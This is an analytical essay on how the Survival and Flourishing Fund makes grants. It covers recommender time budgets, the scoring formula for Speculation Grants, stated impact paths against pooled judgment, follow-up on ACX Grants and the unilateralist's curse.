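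He felt most confident when he had one signal that was very hard to fake, such as a person he trusted vouching for the project or an achievement he could check himself. He admitted that this favored insiders. He tried to correct for it but doubted that he had done enough, and he apologized to outsiders whose projects might have convinced him if he had spent more time on them.

Applicants had also taken his 2021 advice about large requests. Many told a clear story with credible names attached and asked for a lot of money, often far more than they had ever spent. He went through the list again to mark down inflated requests and reward modest ones. He also favored groups whose work was hard to explain to other funders. He thought the AI testing group METR did excellent work and that everyone knew it, so he saw value only in a small contribution, as an endorsement.

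He marked down groups that train or recruit people for the field, partly because he thought the field was short of money and time and partly because he expected other recommenders to rank these groups highly. Acting on the second reason carries the same risk as leaving a shared favorite for others to fund.

In 2026 recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours each. If that included three three-hour meetings, as in 2024, and the hour of skimming, each recommender had 20 hours left for 50 evaluations, or 24 minutes per evaluation. Together, the twelve recommenders had 360 hours, including meetings, or 1.8 hours for each of 200 applications. The $63.64 million total works out to about $177,000 per recommender hour.

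Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, wrote that he had consistently spent more than the expected 30 hours, sometimes several times more. Even if every recommender had spent three times the expected hours, the round would still have distributed about $59,000 per hour of their time. It was his fourth round and he already knew many of the applicants, yet he still felt very short of time. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, and that the required steps made recommenders handle each application several times to little purpose.

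The typical grant is therefore probably based on one or two people's careful reading, perhaps a phone call, and what the recommenders already knew. Their prior knowledge may be worth more than the reading. Someone who has followed a research group for five years can judge it better in 20 minutes than a stranger could in a day. The process is weakest for applicants the recommenders don't know, because they have only those 20 minutes to judge them.

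### A recommender's complaints in 2026

In July 2026, while the round was still under way, a Main Track recommender named Zach published *SFF is very suboptimal*. He liked the basic design, in which several people with different views compete for the funder's trust, but thought SFF carried it out badly. Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), answered many of the points in a comment:

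| Complaint | Reply |
|---|---|
| The required work took much more than 30 hours. | Apart from about 80 more applications to skim, it was the same as in 2025. |
| Skimming everything in an hour was unfeasible, and bugs at first made it impossible. | The known bug affected three applications, and SFC fixed it within a day of the report. |
| The software regularly deleted saved changes. | The edit log showed one of Zach's notes reverting to an older version and three losing text, all recoverable. |
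| AI-generated names for the applications were confusing. | Staff chose the names by hand, and many organizations have similar names. |
| Recommenders had poor ways of dividing the work. | They did divide it, by marking their interest and claiming applications. |
| The application form is so long that it puts off promising projects. | A shorter one would bring in more low-effort applications, which would compete for attention. |
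| Applicants must submit a second application explaining why they need money quickly. | It is part of the same form, and the question is optional. |
| Decisions take five months and come once a year. | Speculators approved over $8 million in faster grants in April and May. |
| SFF apparently doesn't interview its users. | It does, though more interviews would be valuable. |

Some of these replies, such as those about the names and the second application, resolve the concerns they address, but the one about workload doesn't. The requirements are the same as in 2025, but they may never have fitted into 30 hours, and Mowshowitz's experience suggests they didn't. Zach also pointed out that recommenders have a reason to work longer, because the funder decides at the end how much money each one directs and tends to give more to those who put in more time.

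The answer about speed is only partly convincing. Faster grants help small projects, but $8 million is about an eighth of what the Main Round later distributed. A group that needs a year's funding before it can hire still has to wait for the main decision, and its plans may change in the meantime.

Critics and defenders of the form's length both have a point. One commenter, used to applications of over 100 pages for the US National Institutes of Health, found SFF's form much easier but full of near-duplicate questions. Cutting the duplicates would save honest applicants time without making the form much more attractive to careless ones. The length has also defeated part of its purpose, since Zach thinks he did not read any application in full, and recommenders often worked from AI summaries.

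Ethan did not answer the complaints that bear most directly on who gets money. Zach thought that several recommenders were poor choices and that many lacked experience or misunderstood the curves they were drawing. One experienced recommender initially entered curves on which no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, then extended some of them after Zach objected. A recommender from the round endorsed the whole post and said they might be the person in question, though they thought the limit made more sense in context.

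Matching Pledges caused similar trouble. The organizers explained the details only at the end, and Zach expected that several recommenders had left the settings at their defaults. Defaults that overestimate outside donations would move money toward applicants with pledges, even if no recommender intended this.

He also described problems that better software wouldn't fix. Nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next, and recommenders don't normally see what professional grantmakers know about an applicant. Recommenders also pay too little attention to how long an applicant's money will last, or to whether a larger funder would cover the same costs. SFF can't make private grants, and it can't do much to steer the organizations it funds or coordinate with other funders. Applicants can hardly predict what they will receive.

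Zach estimated that the grants achieve "probably over half" of the value that a better system would get from the same budget. This is a guess based on past rounds, his expectations for the current one, and general reasoning about the process. He made it before the funders had decided anything, and it partly reflects his disagreements with other recommenders over which projects are good. He also considered SFF substantially better than nothing, provided it doesn't crowd out similar efforts.

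The testimony about the process itself is stronger, because it comes from more than one person. Mowshowitz thought Zach's specific criticisms were valid, though he viewed SFF positively overall. Zach predicted that at least three of the five other Main Track recommenders would report a negative experience if SFF asked them. Recommenders are also unusually free to criticize the process publicly, because they don't work for SFF and so have less reason to protect its reputation than employees would.

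The recommender who endorsed Zach's post had a more serious concern but withheld it because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled a final policy in September. The recommender didn't say what the policy was about, but it may have been eligibility, since Zach complained of confusing new rules meant to keep "advocacy" projects from taking a large share of the money. A follow-up comment suggests that the fuller criticism is unlikely to appear, because Lightcone Commons had since resolved many of the problems and publishing it would feel like kicking SFF when it was down.

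Lightcone Commons drops many of the requirements that Zach and Mowshowitz disliked. Habryka lets its evaluators, who do the same job as SFF's recommenders, skip the meetings and ignore applications outside their expertise. The application has four required sections, and he plans to hold a round every three months. Evaluators can continue from one round to the next and see earlier comments on an applicant, which should help with the lack of institutional memory. He tells them to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work at the start and 20 to 30 more each round. He pays them 2% of the money they direct.

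These changes disadvantage unknown applicants. Lightcone's staff rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators see it, and one commenter asked whether the staff's preferences would steer the money. If an application falls outside every evaluator's specialty, the staff's rating may be the only close review it gets. SFF's rules waste a lot of its recommenders' time, but they also make someone look at applications like these.

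## Speculation Grants and how later rounds score them

An applicant that is running out of money may not be able to wait for a round to finish. In 2022, SFF and Tallinn therefore selected about 20 volunteers and gave each a budget to approve grants at any time of year. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, these Speculators had about $4 million between them. Each chose grants alone, so a grant might not match SFF's own long-term aims.

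The total later reached about $10 million, while there were still about 20 Speculators. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* reports that by February 2025 there were about 40, with roughly $20 million. The average budget per Speculator had thus risen from $200,000 to $500,000. Tallinn supplies the money, and he or an SFF adviser picks the Speculators.

### From request to payment

A Speculator can approve a request without anyone's consent, but SFF expects them to tell the other Speculators. Approval can come within a week, though some Speculators wait until after the round's deadline so they can compare all the applicants. A charity typically receives the money about 20 business days after approval, but checks by the donor-advised fund can add one to three months.

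The recommenders still evaluate the application in the usual way, and SFF subtracts the Speculation Grant from whatever they recommend. If the grant was Y and the round recommends Z, the further payment is:

max(0, Z − Y)

The recipient therefore ends up with the larger of the two sums. Four organizations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results show how this works:

| Organization | Speculation Grant | Later recommendation | Further payment | Total |
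|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $200,000 | $1,635,000 | $1,435,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Open Memetics Institute | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $433,911 | $289,000 | $0 | $433,911 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $0 | $235,000 |

An organization couldn't safely hire anyone with a grant that SFF might reclaim months later, so it makes sense to let the recipient keep the larger sum. A Speculation Grant is an early payment unless the recommenders later recommend less than the organization has already received, and only then does it cost Tallinn extra. That happened to seven of the organizations listed in 2025, and the excess came to $0.59 million out of $7.67 million in listed Speculation Grants.

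These figures seem to leave out applicants that received a Speculation Grant and then no recommendation. About 120 applications reached the recommenders in 2025, but the published list has only 88 entries. The seven listed cases account for the whole $0.59 million, so that total excludes any grants to the other 30 or so applicants. If each of those applicants received $40,000, the median for the listed ones, that would add about $1.2 million. Roughly a fifth of the Speculation Grant money would then have gone beyond what the recommenders supported.

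### The scoring formula

SFF records each Speculation Grant as an "impact future", named after financial contracts whose payoff depends on a later price. The payoff of an impact future is a change in the Speculator's budget, which is only an entry in a spreadsheet, and the Speculator never receives money.

In SFF's hypothetical example, a Speculator named Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000. The next round's recommenders determine what the grant was worth in "first dollars". The most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round counts as $1, and every other dollar counts in proportion. A special run of the simulator, without other funders or the option to hold money back, adds up the value of the first $50,000 recommended for Beta. If the total is $33,000, Beta's average dollar was worth 66% as much as the best dollar in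 the round.

Tallinn also chooses a settlement budget, which is the total he wants to put back into the Speculators' budgets. The rest is arithmetic:

multiplier = settlement budget ÷ first-dollar value of all the Speculation Grants

return = first-dollar value of this grant × multiplier

If the multiplier is 3, Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her budget becomes $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. If the recommenders had valued the grant at only $10,000, she would have gotten back $30,000 and ended with $180,000. At this multiplier, she breaks even when Beta's average dollar is worth a third as much as the best dollar.

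Because Tallinn fixes the total, Speculators compete with each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each approve $50,000, nobody else approves anything, and Tallinn puts back the $100,000 they spent. If Alice's grant is worth $33,000 and Bob's $17,000, the multiplier is 2, so she gets $66,000 and he gets $34,000. If Bob's grant had also been worth $33,000, each would have received $50,000, which is $16,000 less for Alice even though her own grant was just as good.

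### Predicting the next recommenders

Alice's return depends on how the recommenders score the grant, not on what the Beta Institute achieves with the $50,000. They score it within months, before most projects can show results, and work largely from the same application Alice read. SFF generally does not follow grantees later. Alice therefore gains by predicting the recommenders' opinion, and if they overrate Beta, she gains by overrating it too.

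The formula also has no stated penalty for harm. Suppose ten Speculators each approve one $50,000 grant and Tallinn puts back $500,000. One grant has a 10% chance of looking 100 times as valuable per dollar as each of the other nine, and is otherwise worthless or harmful. If it succeeds, every dollar of the other grants is worth only a cent in first dollars, and the Speculator who approved it gets about $459,000 of the $500,000. That Speculator's expected return is about $46,000, almost the full cost of the grant, and it stays the same however much damage the grant might do.

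Recommenders rarely enter values that far apart, so such a windfall is unlikely. Zvi Mowshowitz also says people in SFF's process agree not to game the system and shut out those who try. But a Speculator who sincerely believes in a dangerous project isn't gaming the system, and the scoring gives them little reason to be careful.

### Wider judgment or safer guesses

Some early Speculators used their freedom to fund causes far from SFF's usual interests. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson invited readers of his blog to suggest small, little-known charities for his $200,000 budget (Aaronson, 2022). He was interested in endangered species, neglected approaches to climate change and science education for gifted children. He did not plan to focus on AI risk because others at SFF already covered it well.

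SFF's list of early Speculation Grants has 24 entries worth about $1.7 million. Eight went to math, science and coding education, including the Eugene Math Circle and the Summer Science Program. These eight total $190,000, so most or all of them probably came from Aaronson's budget, although the list doesn't show which Speculator made each grant.

The scoring makes this breadth hard to sustain. If the next recommenders see no value in math camps, a Speculator who spends $200,000 on them gets nothing back, while one who spends $200,000 as successfully as Alice spent her $50,000 has $396,000 for the next round. SFF explicitly lets Speculators fund things the recommenders are unlikely to value, but over several rounds the formula moves budget toward Speculators who accurately predict what the recommenders will value.

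Speculators have to make these predictions without knowing who the recommenders will be. This may encourage conformity, depending on how the simulator combines opinions, which SFF describes only loosely. Suppose one in ten potential recommenders would love an unusual project and the others would give it nothing. A random group of twelve has a 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, chance of including at least one who loves it. If one enthusiast is enough for a high score, the project will probably score well. If the score is an average of all twelve opinions, its expected value is only a tenth of what an enthusiast would give, and a Speculator would do better with something most recommenders mildly like.

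The uncertainty is also smaller than it sounds, because Speculators and recommenders overlap. Seven of the 18 Speculators whom SFF names have also served as recommenders, among them Mowshowitz, Habryka and Nate Soares. When a recommender has also approved a Speculation Grant, SFF removes that person's values before scoring the grant. This stops people from grading their own decisions, but colleagues with similar views can still grade each other's. The program has probably increased the number of people making judgments much more than the range of their outlooks.

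### Getting into a round

Speculation Grants became far more important in 2024. In its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for the first time required every applicant to request one and said it would discard applications without a request. SFF guaranteed consideration only to applicants that received a grant. A Speculator must now spend part of a budget to guarantee that an applicant is considered, even if the applicant has no urgent need for money.

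This partly explains why many of the grants are small. Of the 82 entries with a Speculation Grant in the 2025 list, half received $40,000 or less. The Future Society got $10,000 before the recommenders proposed $336,000, and SecureBio got $20,000 before they proposed $754,000. Grants this small can't sustain organizations of that size for long, but they get their applications into the round.

The scoring also favors small grants because value curves fall. An organization's first $10,000 scores better per dollar than its first $300,000. Suppose a Speculator has $300,000 and sees 30 equally good organizations, each with a marginal value that starts at 0.9 first dollars and falls in a straight line to zero at $900,000. With a multiplier of 3, giving everything to one organization returns $675,000, while giving $10,000 to each of the 30 returns $805,500. A Speculator who wants a larger budget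 should admit many strong applicants with small grants and leave the larger sums to the round.

An applicant needs the support of only one of about 40 Speculators, but that helps less if none of them are familiar with its work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has no specialized Speculators for its tracks or theme rounds, so an animal welfare project has to persuade someone from the general group before the animal welfare recommenders are sure to see it.

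SFF says recommenders rarely use their power to add an application that the Speculators passed over. Six of the 88 entries in the 2025 list show no Speculation Grant. The recommendations for these six total about $1.38 million, including $600,000 for the Civic AI Security Program. Two of the six are from groups that had a Speculation Grant for their other listed project, and the list may omit some grants. If recommenders added the other four, the Speculators passed over several applications that recommenders found well worth funding.

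### What "over 95%" means

SFF tells applicants that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Since a Speculation Grant is the normal way into a round, almost every application evaluated will have one, whether Speculators approve most requests or very few. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, wrongly reports the figure as meaning that over 95% of applicants get a Speculation Grant automatically.

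The approval rate can't be calculated from SFF's published figures, because they don't include the total number of applications. If 95% of the roughly 200 applications in the 2026 Main Round had a Speculation Grant, Speculators approved about 190 of them. The rate depends on how many others applied:

| Total applications (hypothetical) | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 63% |
| 500 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 19% |

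The true rate is probably well below 95%. In his reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, Ethan of SFC wrote that both Speculators and recommenders faced a "flood of applications", which would be an odd description if nearly all the applications deserved a grant.

Speculators' limited time or unwillingness to back a project is more likely to keep applicants out than a shortage of money. Speculators approved about $8 million in April and May 2026, an average of about $42,000 for each of 190 applications. At that average, the roughly $20 million they had in early 2025 would have funded about 475. Recommenders must at least skim the applications that get through, but SFF's public rules set no such minimum for Speculators, so some applicants who miss a round may not have had their applications read carefully by anyone.

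## How pooled judgment differs from scoring a stated causal path

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks applicants for the kind of statement that theory-of-impact review relies on. The *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, which a newer form has since replaced, had a required question called "Plan for impact". Charities had one to three sentences to explain how their work over the next few years would improve humanity's long-term prospects, and what part the requested money would play. The *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) contains the same question, word for word, so recommenders have had stated plans to read since at least 2021.

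Theory-of-impact review specifies what a judge should consider, while the S-Process turns several judges' opinions into grants and lets each judge decide what to consider. A funder could use both by having recommenders score every step of a plan and then draw curves based on the scores, although SFF's algorithm requires only the curves.

### What funders ask for

Most of SFF's other questions were about money, and the answers help a recommender draw a value curve. Applicants gave a base amount that they were fairly sure they could use, and could add a larger "ambitious" amount with its own budget. They explained how their plans would change if they got, say, half the base amount, and named the smallest grant worth making. If an applicant named $10,000 and the S-Process allocated only $5,000, SFF passed the $5,000 on to others. This keeps a group that needs $150,000 to hire anyone from ending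 up with half a salary, although it may get nothing.

SFF also asked applicants how confident they were that they would spend the money as planned, and suggested answers such as being 60% sure of one thing and 80% sure of another. The question covered only spending, so an applicant could answer that they were 90% sure of hiring two engineers while having no idea whether anyone would use what the engineers built.

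Some questions had little to do with the plan. Applicants had to list funders that had turned them down and guess why, and could mention earlier supporters that had stopped giving. They could also add up to three links that SFF's advisers would find "legibly impressive and interesting". A recommender learns from these answers what other people think of the organization, which may matter more than three sentences about impact.

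The Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds is now closing, described what it wanted for its first round of 2025 by type of work: research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), support for people working on them, building up the field, and better governance of powerful technologies. It also welcomed people who wanted to move into such work. A career changer's impact depends on jobs they don't have yet, so a reviewer who insisted on a detailed path to impact would reject most of them. Still, one of the fund's managers once wrote that they would be particularly excited to see biosecurity applications with a fairly clear path to impact.

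Coefficient Giving chooses the causes it works on by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and Jaan Tallinn explains his own focus on existential risk in the same terms. Sarah Constantin, in *Some Ways I Think About Evaluating Grant Applications*, sets out the three as fractions:

importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

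neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When the fractions are multiplied, everything cancels except good done per extra dollar, which is what a value curve is supposed to record. Constantin has evaluated applications for SFF and for ACX Grants, a small program run by the blogger Scott Alexander. She finds the framework useful for arguing about projects but sees little value in putting numbers on it. She writes that people often judge goodness by intuition and have no principled way to put every kind of goodness on one scale. SFF's recommenders still have to enter a number, but they can estimate good done per extra dollar directly, without working through the fractions.

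### Two reviewers and one path

One group from the first section wants $300,000 to build a test of whether an AI model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. Two reviewers estimate the chance that each step of its plan succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers build a reliable test | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
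| AI companies run it before releasing a model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| A bad result leads to safeguards or a delay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three steps, multiplied | 0.15 | 0.01 | |

Reviewer A gives the whole path a 15% chance and reviewer B gives it 1%. The funder could average their estimates for each step and then multiply the averages, which gives 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.06. It could instead multiply each reviewer's estimates first and then average the two results, which gives 0.08. If the funder supports anything above 0.07, it would reject the group using the first method but fund it using the second, even though neither reviewer changed an estimate.

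The gap arises because A is more optimistic than B about both of the first two steps. For any two steps,

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance is positive when the same reviewer gives the higher estimate for both steps. On the first step, A's estimate is 0.25 above the average and B's is 0.25 below it. On the second, A's is 0.15 above and B's is 0.15 below. The covariance is therefore 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, and multiplying it by the 0.5 for the third step gives about 0.019, the whole difference between the two methods. If the reviewers swapped their estimates for the second step, the covariance would be negative. Averaging the steps first would still give 0.06, but averaging the products would give only 0.04.

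Which method is better depends on why the reviewers disagree. If one of them understands the situation, the other doesn't, and the funder can't tell which, the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.01, so the funder should use the average, 0.08. But suppose B has built tests like this one and A used to work at an AI company. The funder should then trust B on the first step and A on the second, which gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. It can do this only if the reviewers estimated each step separately.

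The S-Process uses none of these figures. A funds the testing group if it ranks high enough among A's options. Suppose A has $300,000 left to direct, and another applicant wants the same sum for a project that would do just as much good if it worked. If A gives that project a 10% chance of working, the money goes to the testing group. At 20%, the testing group gets nothing from A, even though A's estimate for the testing group is twice the bar of 0.07.

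Unless B persuades A or the funder, B's low opinion matters only through the Synthetic Mean Recommender. That recommender's average is closer to the 0.08 calculation than to the 0.06 one because it combines finished judgments rather than separate steps.

### The case for writing the steps down

B's estimates show the group where its plan is weakest. The group could respond to the 0.1 estimate by building a small prototype, or to the 0.2 by getting a company to promise to run the test. If B had only drawn a low value curve, neither the group nor A would know which problem the group should work on.

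A stated path also makes a project easier to judge afterwards. Alexander's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) includes a report from a grantee who wanted to improve flu vaccines by influencing how the World Health Organization selects strains. The grant mainly paid for computer modeling, which the grantee expects to publish. But after attending the organization's meetings, the grantee concluded that changing the selection wasn't feasible. The people consulted thought that a possible short-term rise in vaccine hesitancy outweighed a less tangible benefit later. A reader who knows the intended path can see that the research worked but the adoption step failed, while someone who saw only the publication might call the grant a success. Knowing which step failed is useful to the next funder that gets a similar proposal.

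Explicit claims also give judges something to check. In SFF's 2021 round, some recommenders worried that an organization had based its claims of impact on an invalid calculation and had not corrected it after someone pointed out the problem. The organization still got a lot of money, but less than it otherwise would have. Zvi Mowshowitz redid the calculation and found that the organization was having plenty of impact anyway. He thought the issue would never have come up if the organization had made no such claim. An applicant can therefore lose money by being specific, unless judges also mark down applicants that are too vague to check.

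### The case for judging the whole project

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can make a good project look unlikely to succeed. Reviewers are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so a longer list of steps tends to produce a lower number. Three steps at 0.8 each give 0.51, and six give 0.26. If the longer list only describes the same plan in more detail, the estimate falls even though the plan is just as likely to succeed.

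Scoring a single path also leaves out other ways to succeed. If AI companies ignore the pathogen test, a government might still adopt it. Suppose A gives that route a 5% chance, independent of the first. The chance that at least one route works is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.95, or about 19%, compared with 15% for the first route alone. Constantin likes public collections of information, such as a list of everyone's AI safety research, partly because they would be valuable in many possible futures. A reviewer who scored only one use of such a collection would undervalue it.

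Some of what a judge knows is also hard to express as a step in a causal path, such as the chance that a company will run a test. Constantin considers it very strong evidence for an applicant if she already knows the person is trustworthy or likes how they think. An applicant she doesn't know can rarely offer evidence as good in an application she has little time to read. She also gives weight to skill and effort, because a capable person who has already put a lot of work into a project probably believed in it, and she has reason to respect that person's judgment.

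The argument is strongest for exploratory research. A mathematician who studies how an ideally rational agent would reason may not know which result will matter or who will use it. In 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz still saw great value in this kind of research, though he emphasized it less than in 2021 because he thought advanced AI might arrive soon. He acknowledged that it is hard to fund abstract math on the chance that it changes the world.

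The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its approach as "hits-based giving", which means backing projects that will probably fail because a few may succeed enormously. A project with a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good is worth 10 units on average, twice as much as one with a 50% chance of doing 10. A bar set on probability alone would reject the first project. A reviewer can still state the causal path and avoid this error by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, then multiplying the result by the good the project would do if it succeeded.

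Nobody else can tell whether a recommender's unstated reasons are good or bad. Constantin distinguishes wanting to fund one's friends, which she calls bias, from knowing that someone is trustworthy, which she calls evidence. Both lead to the same high value curve, and the recommender who drew it may not be sure which one influenced them.

### Impact stories inside the S-Process

The S-Process doesn't score plans, but in 2021 Mowshowitz still listed a "legible impact story" among the things that would help an applicant, meaning a story that fits a cause and a type of benefit recommenders already recognize. A group that promised papers explaining why AI companies are tempted to cut corners on safety could pass because everyone accepted that such papers have some effect. Vague plans to gain influence or to pass money on to other groups got a similar reception. He thought the recommenders shared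 a conventional idea of which activities counted, largely those that increased the influence of effective altruism.

Ambitious projects had a harder time. An organization that tried a few long shots and had nothing concrete to show for them would start to look incompetent, while one with a series of small successes looked reliable. Mowshowitz compared this to academia, where researchers also have to keep showing results to get their next grant.

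Ties to insiders helped because applicants who had them knew that SFF existed and what a good application looked like, and recommenders already had opinions of them. Explicit links to effective altruism also earned applicants the benefit of the doubt. If the recommenders trusted a group enough, its plan could be quite vague. Trust and a clear story could partly substitute for each other, but an outsider with an unusual idea had neither.

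Even in 2024, when Mowshowitz deliberately favored groups that were hard to explain, he thought getting people to take enough risks was a huge problem. Organizations have to keep justifying their existence as they raise more money, and a spectacular success earns them little extra because funders often stop once they have covered the budget. He mentioned retroactive funding, in which donors pay for big successes after the fact, as a possible solution, but saw little enthusiasm for it on the necessary scale.

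Constantin has a soft spot for exploration and art that "glorify the human spirit", which would be hard to justify by a causal path to a specific outcome. She also likes to give outsiders their first funding, but she finds it much easier to trust them if they can list concrete accomplishments and link to their work. She uses quick tests too, such as whether someone asking for a research grant has a PhD or is studying for one.

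The AI summaries described in *SFF is very suboptimal* probably help applicants with simple stories, because a summary can preserve most of a three-sentence plan but will lose much of a ten-page argument.

The S-Process lets recommenders fund work without a conventional story about its impact, but only if they choose to. Mowshowitz deliberately did so in 2024, and his description of 2021 suggests that a group of recommenders who don't make that effort will reward much the same stories as other funders. Most recommenders have never published their views, so these accounts can't show which behavior is more common.

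Judges have criteria even when nobody writes them down. *Mo Putera's Quick takes* (Putera, 2023) quotes a comment by Alex Toussaint, whose French company Tornyol makes drones that kill mosquitoes. Toussaint says that investors and grantmakers each have a "reading grid" for evaluating pitches. He says venture capitalists like polished slides, analogies to successful companies, and the prospect of selling a business for a billion dollars within a few years. ACX Grants seemed to prefer founders who were obsessed with a problem, and it supported Tornyol when local venture capitalists would not have. On this view, every funder has a grid, so an unusual project benefits from having several funders with different ones. SFF tries to get some of that variety by changing its recommenders each year.

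### How ACX grantees turned out

ACX Grants offers rare evidence about which kinds of judgment prove reliable. It gave out about $3 million in two rounds, announced in late 2021 and early 2024, and Alexander, a former SFF recommender, asked the grantees what had happened. In *acx grants project updates*, his one-year follow-up on the first round, grantees rated their own progress from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning about as well as expected. Pedro Silva, who was looking for the molecular targets of natural antibiotics, gave himself an 8. Such ratings are easy to collect but hard to compare, since modest expectations are easier to beat.

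Alexander's later conclusions are more useful. He sometimes liked an idea but couldn't see how it would pay off, and worried that it would reach an interesting halfway point and then stall. He writes in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* that this worry proved correct in almost every case and that he should have taken it more seriously. This directly supports theory-of-impact review, because the worry is that the last steps of the path are missing. He funded these projects despite his doubts, so they presumably had other strengths, which apparently weren't enough.

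However, Alexander offers an overall impression, not a count that compares the projects he doubted with the ones he didn't. Without that comparison, we can't tell how well his doubts predicted which projects would stall. If 70% of all the grants stalled, for example, doubts assigned to projects at random would have been right 70% of the time. He also allows that some of the stalled projects may have done good in vague ways he couldn't measure.

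His second finding, which disappointed him, was that grants to people with recognizable credentials, working in high-status ways, usually did better than bets on small, scrappy startups. One of the best performers was Innovate Animal Ag, whose founder had a Yale degree and had been an engineer at Google. The *New York Times* had already profiled it, and Open Philanthropy had funded it. Several promising readers of his blog with interesting ideas for startups floundered. The main exception was the prediction market company Manifold, one of the program's clearest successes.

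One should be careful about applying this to SFF. Nick Laing, replying to Putera, suspected that Alexander had confused people's credentials with the size of their organization. Putera thought the point was mainly about credentials, which seemed to be a hard-to-fake sign of quality. Better performance also doesn't prove that a grant made more difference, since a famous group might have found the money elsewhere. Alexander raised this objection himself, but noted that Innovate Animal Ag did seem to need more money.

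If the finding holds, it supports some of what Mowshowitz disliked about SFF. Recommenders who rely on reputations may be using a good predictor, even if doing so shuts out talented strangers. Alexander also found that applicants who wrote well usually turned out to be worth funding, while those who were hard to understand more often disappointed him. Some of the advantage of a clear story may therefore be deserved, but it should shrink as applicants learn what funders want to hear and use AI to write it. Constantin already runs applications through software that detects AI-written text.

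The follow-up is much less informative about exploratory research. Lobbying groups impressed Alexander most, such as one that helped get Australia to sign an international declaration on AI safety. But he suspected that lobbyists might just be better than scientists at sounding successful. He was most ambivalent about the science grants, many of which had led to published papers but no clear sign that anything useful had changed. One to three years is too short to judge basic research, so these results can't show whether an SFF recommender should fund abstract math.

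The results give some support to hits-based giving. About a fifth of the grants went to startups, and Alexander could find only three that had reached $1 million or more in value. He put their combined value at roughly $50 million but warned that the valuations were old. He also thought the Australian group's work alone repaid a substantial part of the whole program's cost. A reviewer who looked only at the share of grants that succeeded would miss where most of the value came from.

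### Feedback and follow-up

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects no comparable record because it generally doesn't follow its grantees. Its 2026 grants require recipients by default to release their intellectual property openly, with exceptions for things like tamper-detecting hardware that openness might make less effective. But without general tracking, SFF may not find out whether recipients comply.

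The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asked applicants to list earlier SFF grants and describe their history, so recommenders learn something when a grantee applies again. The picture they get is skewed, because a group that wasted its money and closed won't apply again, and neither will one that finished its work and needs nothing more.

ACX Grants shows that follow-up can be inexpensive. Alexander mostly asked grantees to write to him and published summaries of their replies. SFF's 2026 Main Round was several times larger than both ACX rounds together, so even a few hours per grantee would cost little by comparison. Self-reports would be flattering, but SFF would at least learn which projects had ended.

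In 2021, SFF applicants could choose whether to let evaluators share their scores. SFF's later charity form required applicants to let evaluators publish their numerical scores without naming the organization, which SFF said would help it explain the process to outsiders. Anonymous scores could show how much recommenders disagree, but not who was right, because nobody could match a score to what the organization later achieved. Checking that would require scores for named applicants, which evaluators could publish only with a separate, optional permission.

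The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers feedback only to applicants who were recommended for funding, so rejected applicants, who have the most to learn, get none. It also declines to suggest other funders to them. A funder that scored each applicant's stated causal path would have specific reasons to share, though it could still send a one-line rejection.

SFF may already have much of the material it needs. If each of the twelve recommenders in 2026 wrote notes on at least 50 applications, they produced 600 or more notes, an average of three per applicant. Editing them would take time, and recommenders might write less honestly if they knew that applicants would read them. Some notes wouldn't help much, since an applicant can't do a lot about nobody on the panel knowing its director. But an applicant that lost out because recommenders expected a larger funder to pay, or couldn't see who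 would use its research, would know what to address next time.

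## Funding what one recommender favors and others do not

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) designed the S-Process to favor projects "that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that excite every recommender. SFF repeats this in its results and adds that the grants don't especially represent the group's average opinion.

Letting one recommender's support secure funding makes sense when recommenders know different things. Suppose one of twelve recommenders has followed a small research group for years and values its next dollar at 10. The other eleven enter zero, only because they have never heard of the group. If the scores were averaged, the group would get 0.83 and lose to a familiar organization that everyone rates at 2. If one recommender's support is enough, the decision rests with the person who knows the group best.

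A lone enthusiast may have missed a flaw that the other eleven recommenders noticed, and their zeros would look the same whether or not they had noticed one. Mowshowitz complained that the process barely distinguishes an unimpressive project from a terrible one. He was also uneasy that it gives so little weight to how many people support a project. If three recommenders each think an organization could use $1 million, it gets little more than if only one does.

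### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin brought European rabbits to Australia, thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits, but it took only one person misjudging the risk to cause the damage. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case to show what can go wrong when any member of a well-meaning group can act alone.

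In their model, an initiative has a true value V\*, and each of N people estimates it as V\* plus an independent random error. Everyone acts if their own estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V\* is negative, the chance that a particular person acts by mistake is

p = 1 − F(−V\*)

and the chance that at least one person does is

P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

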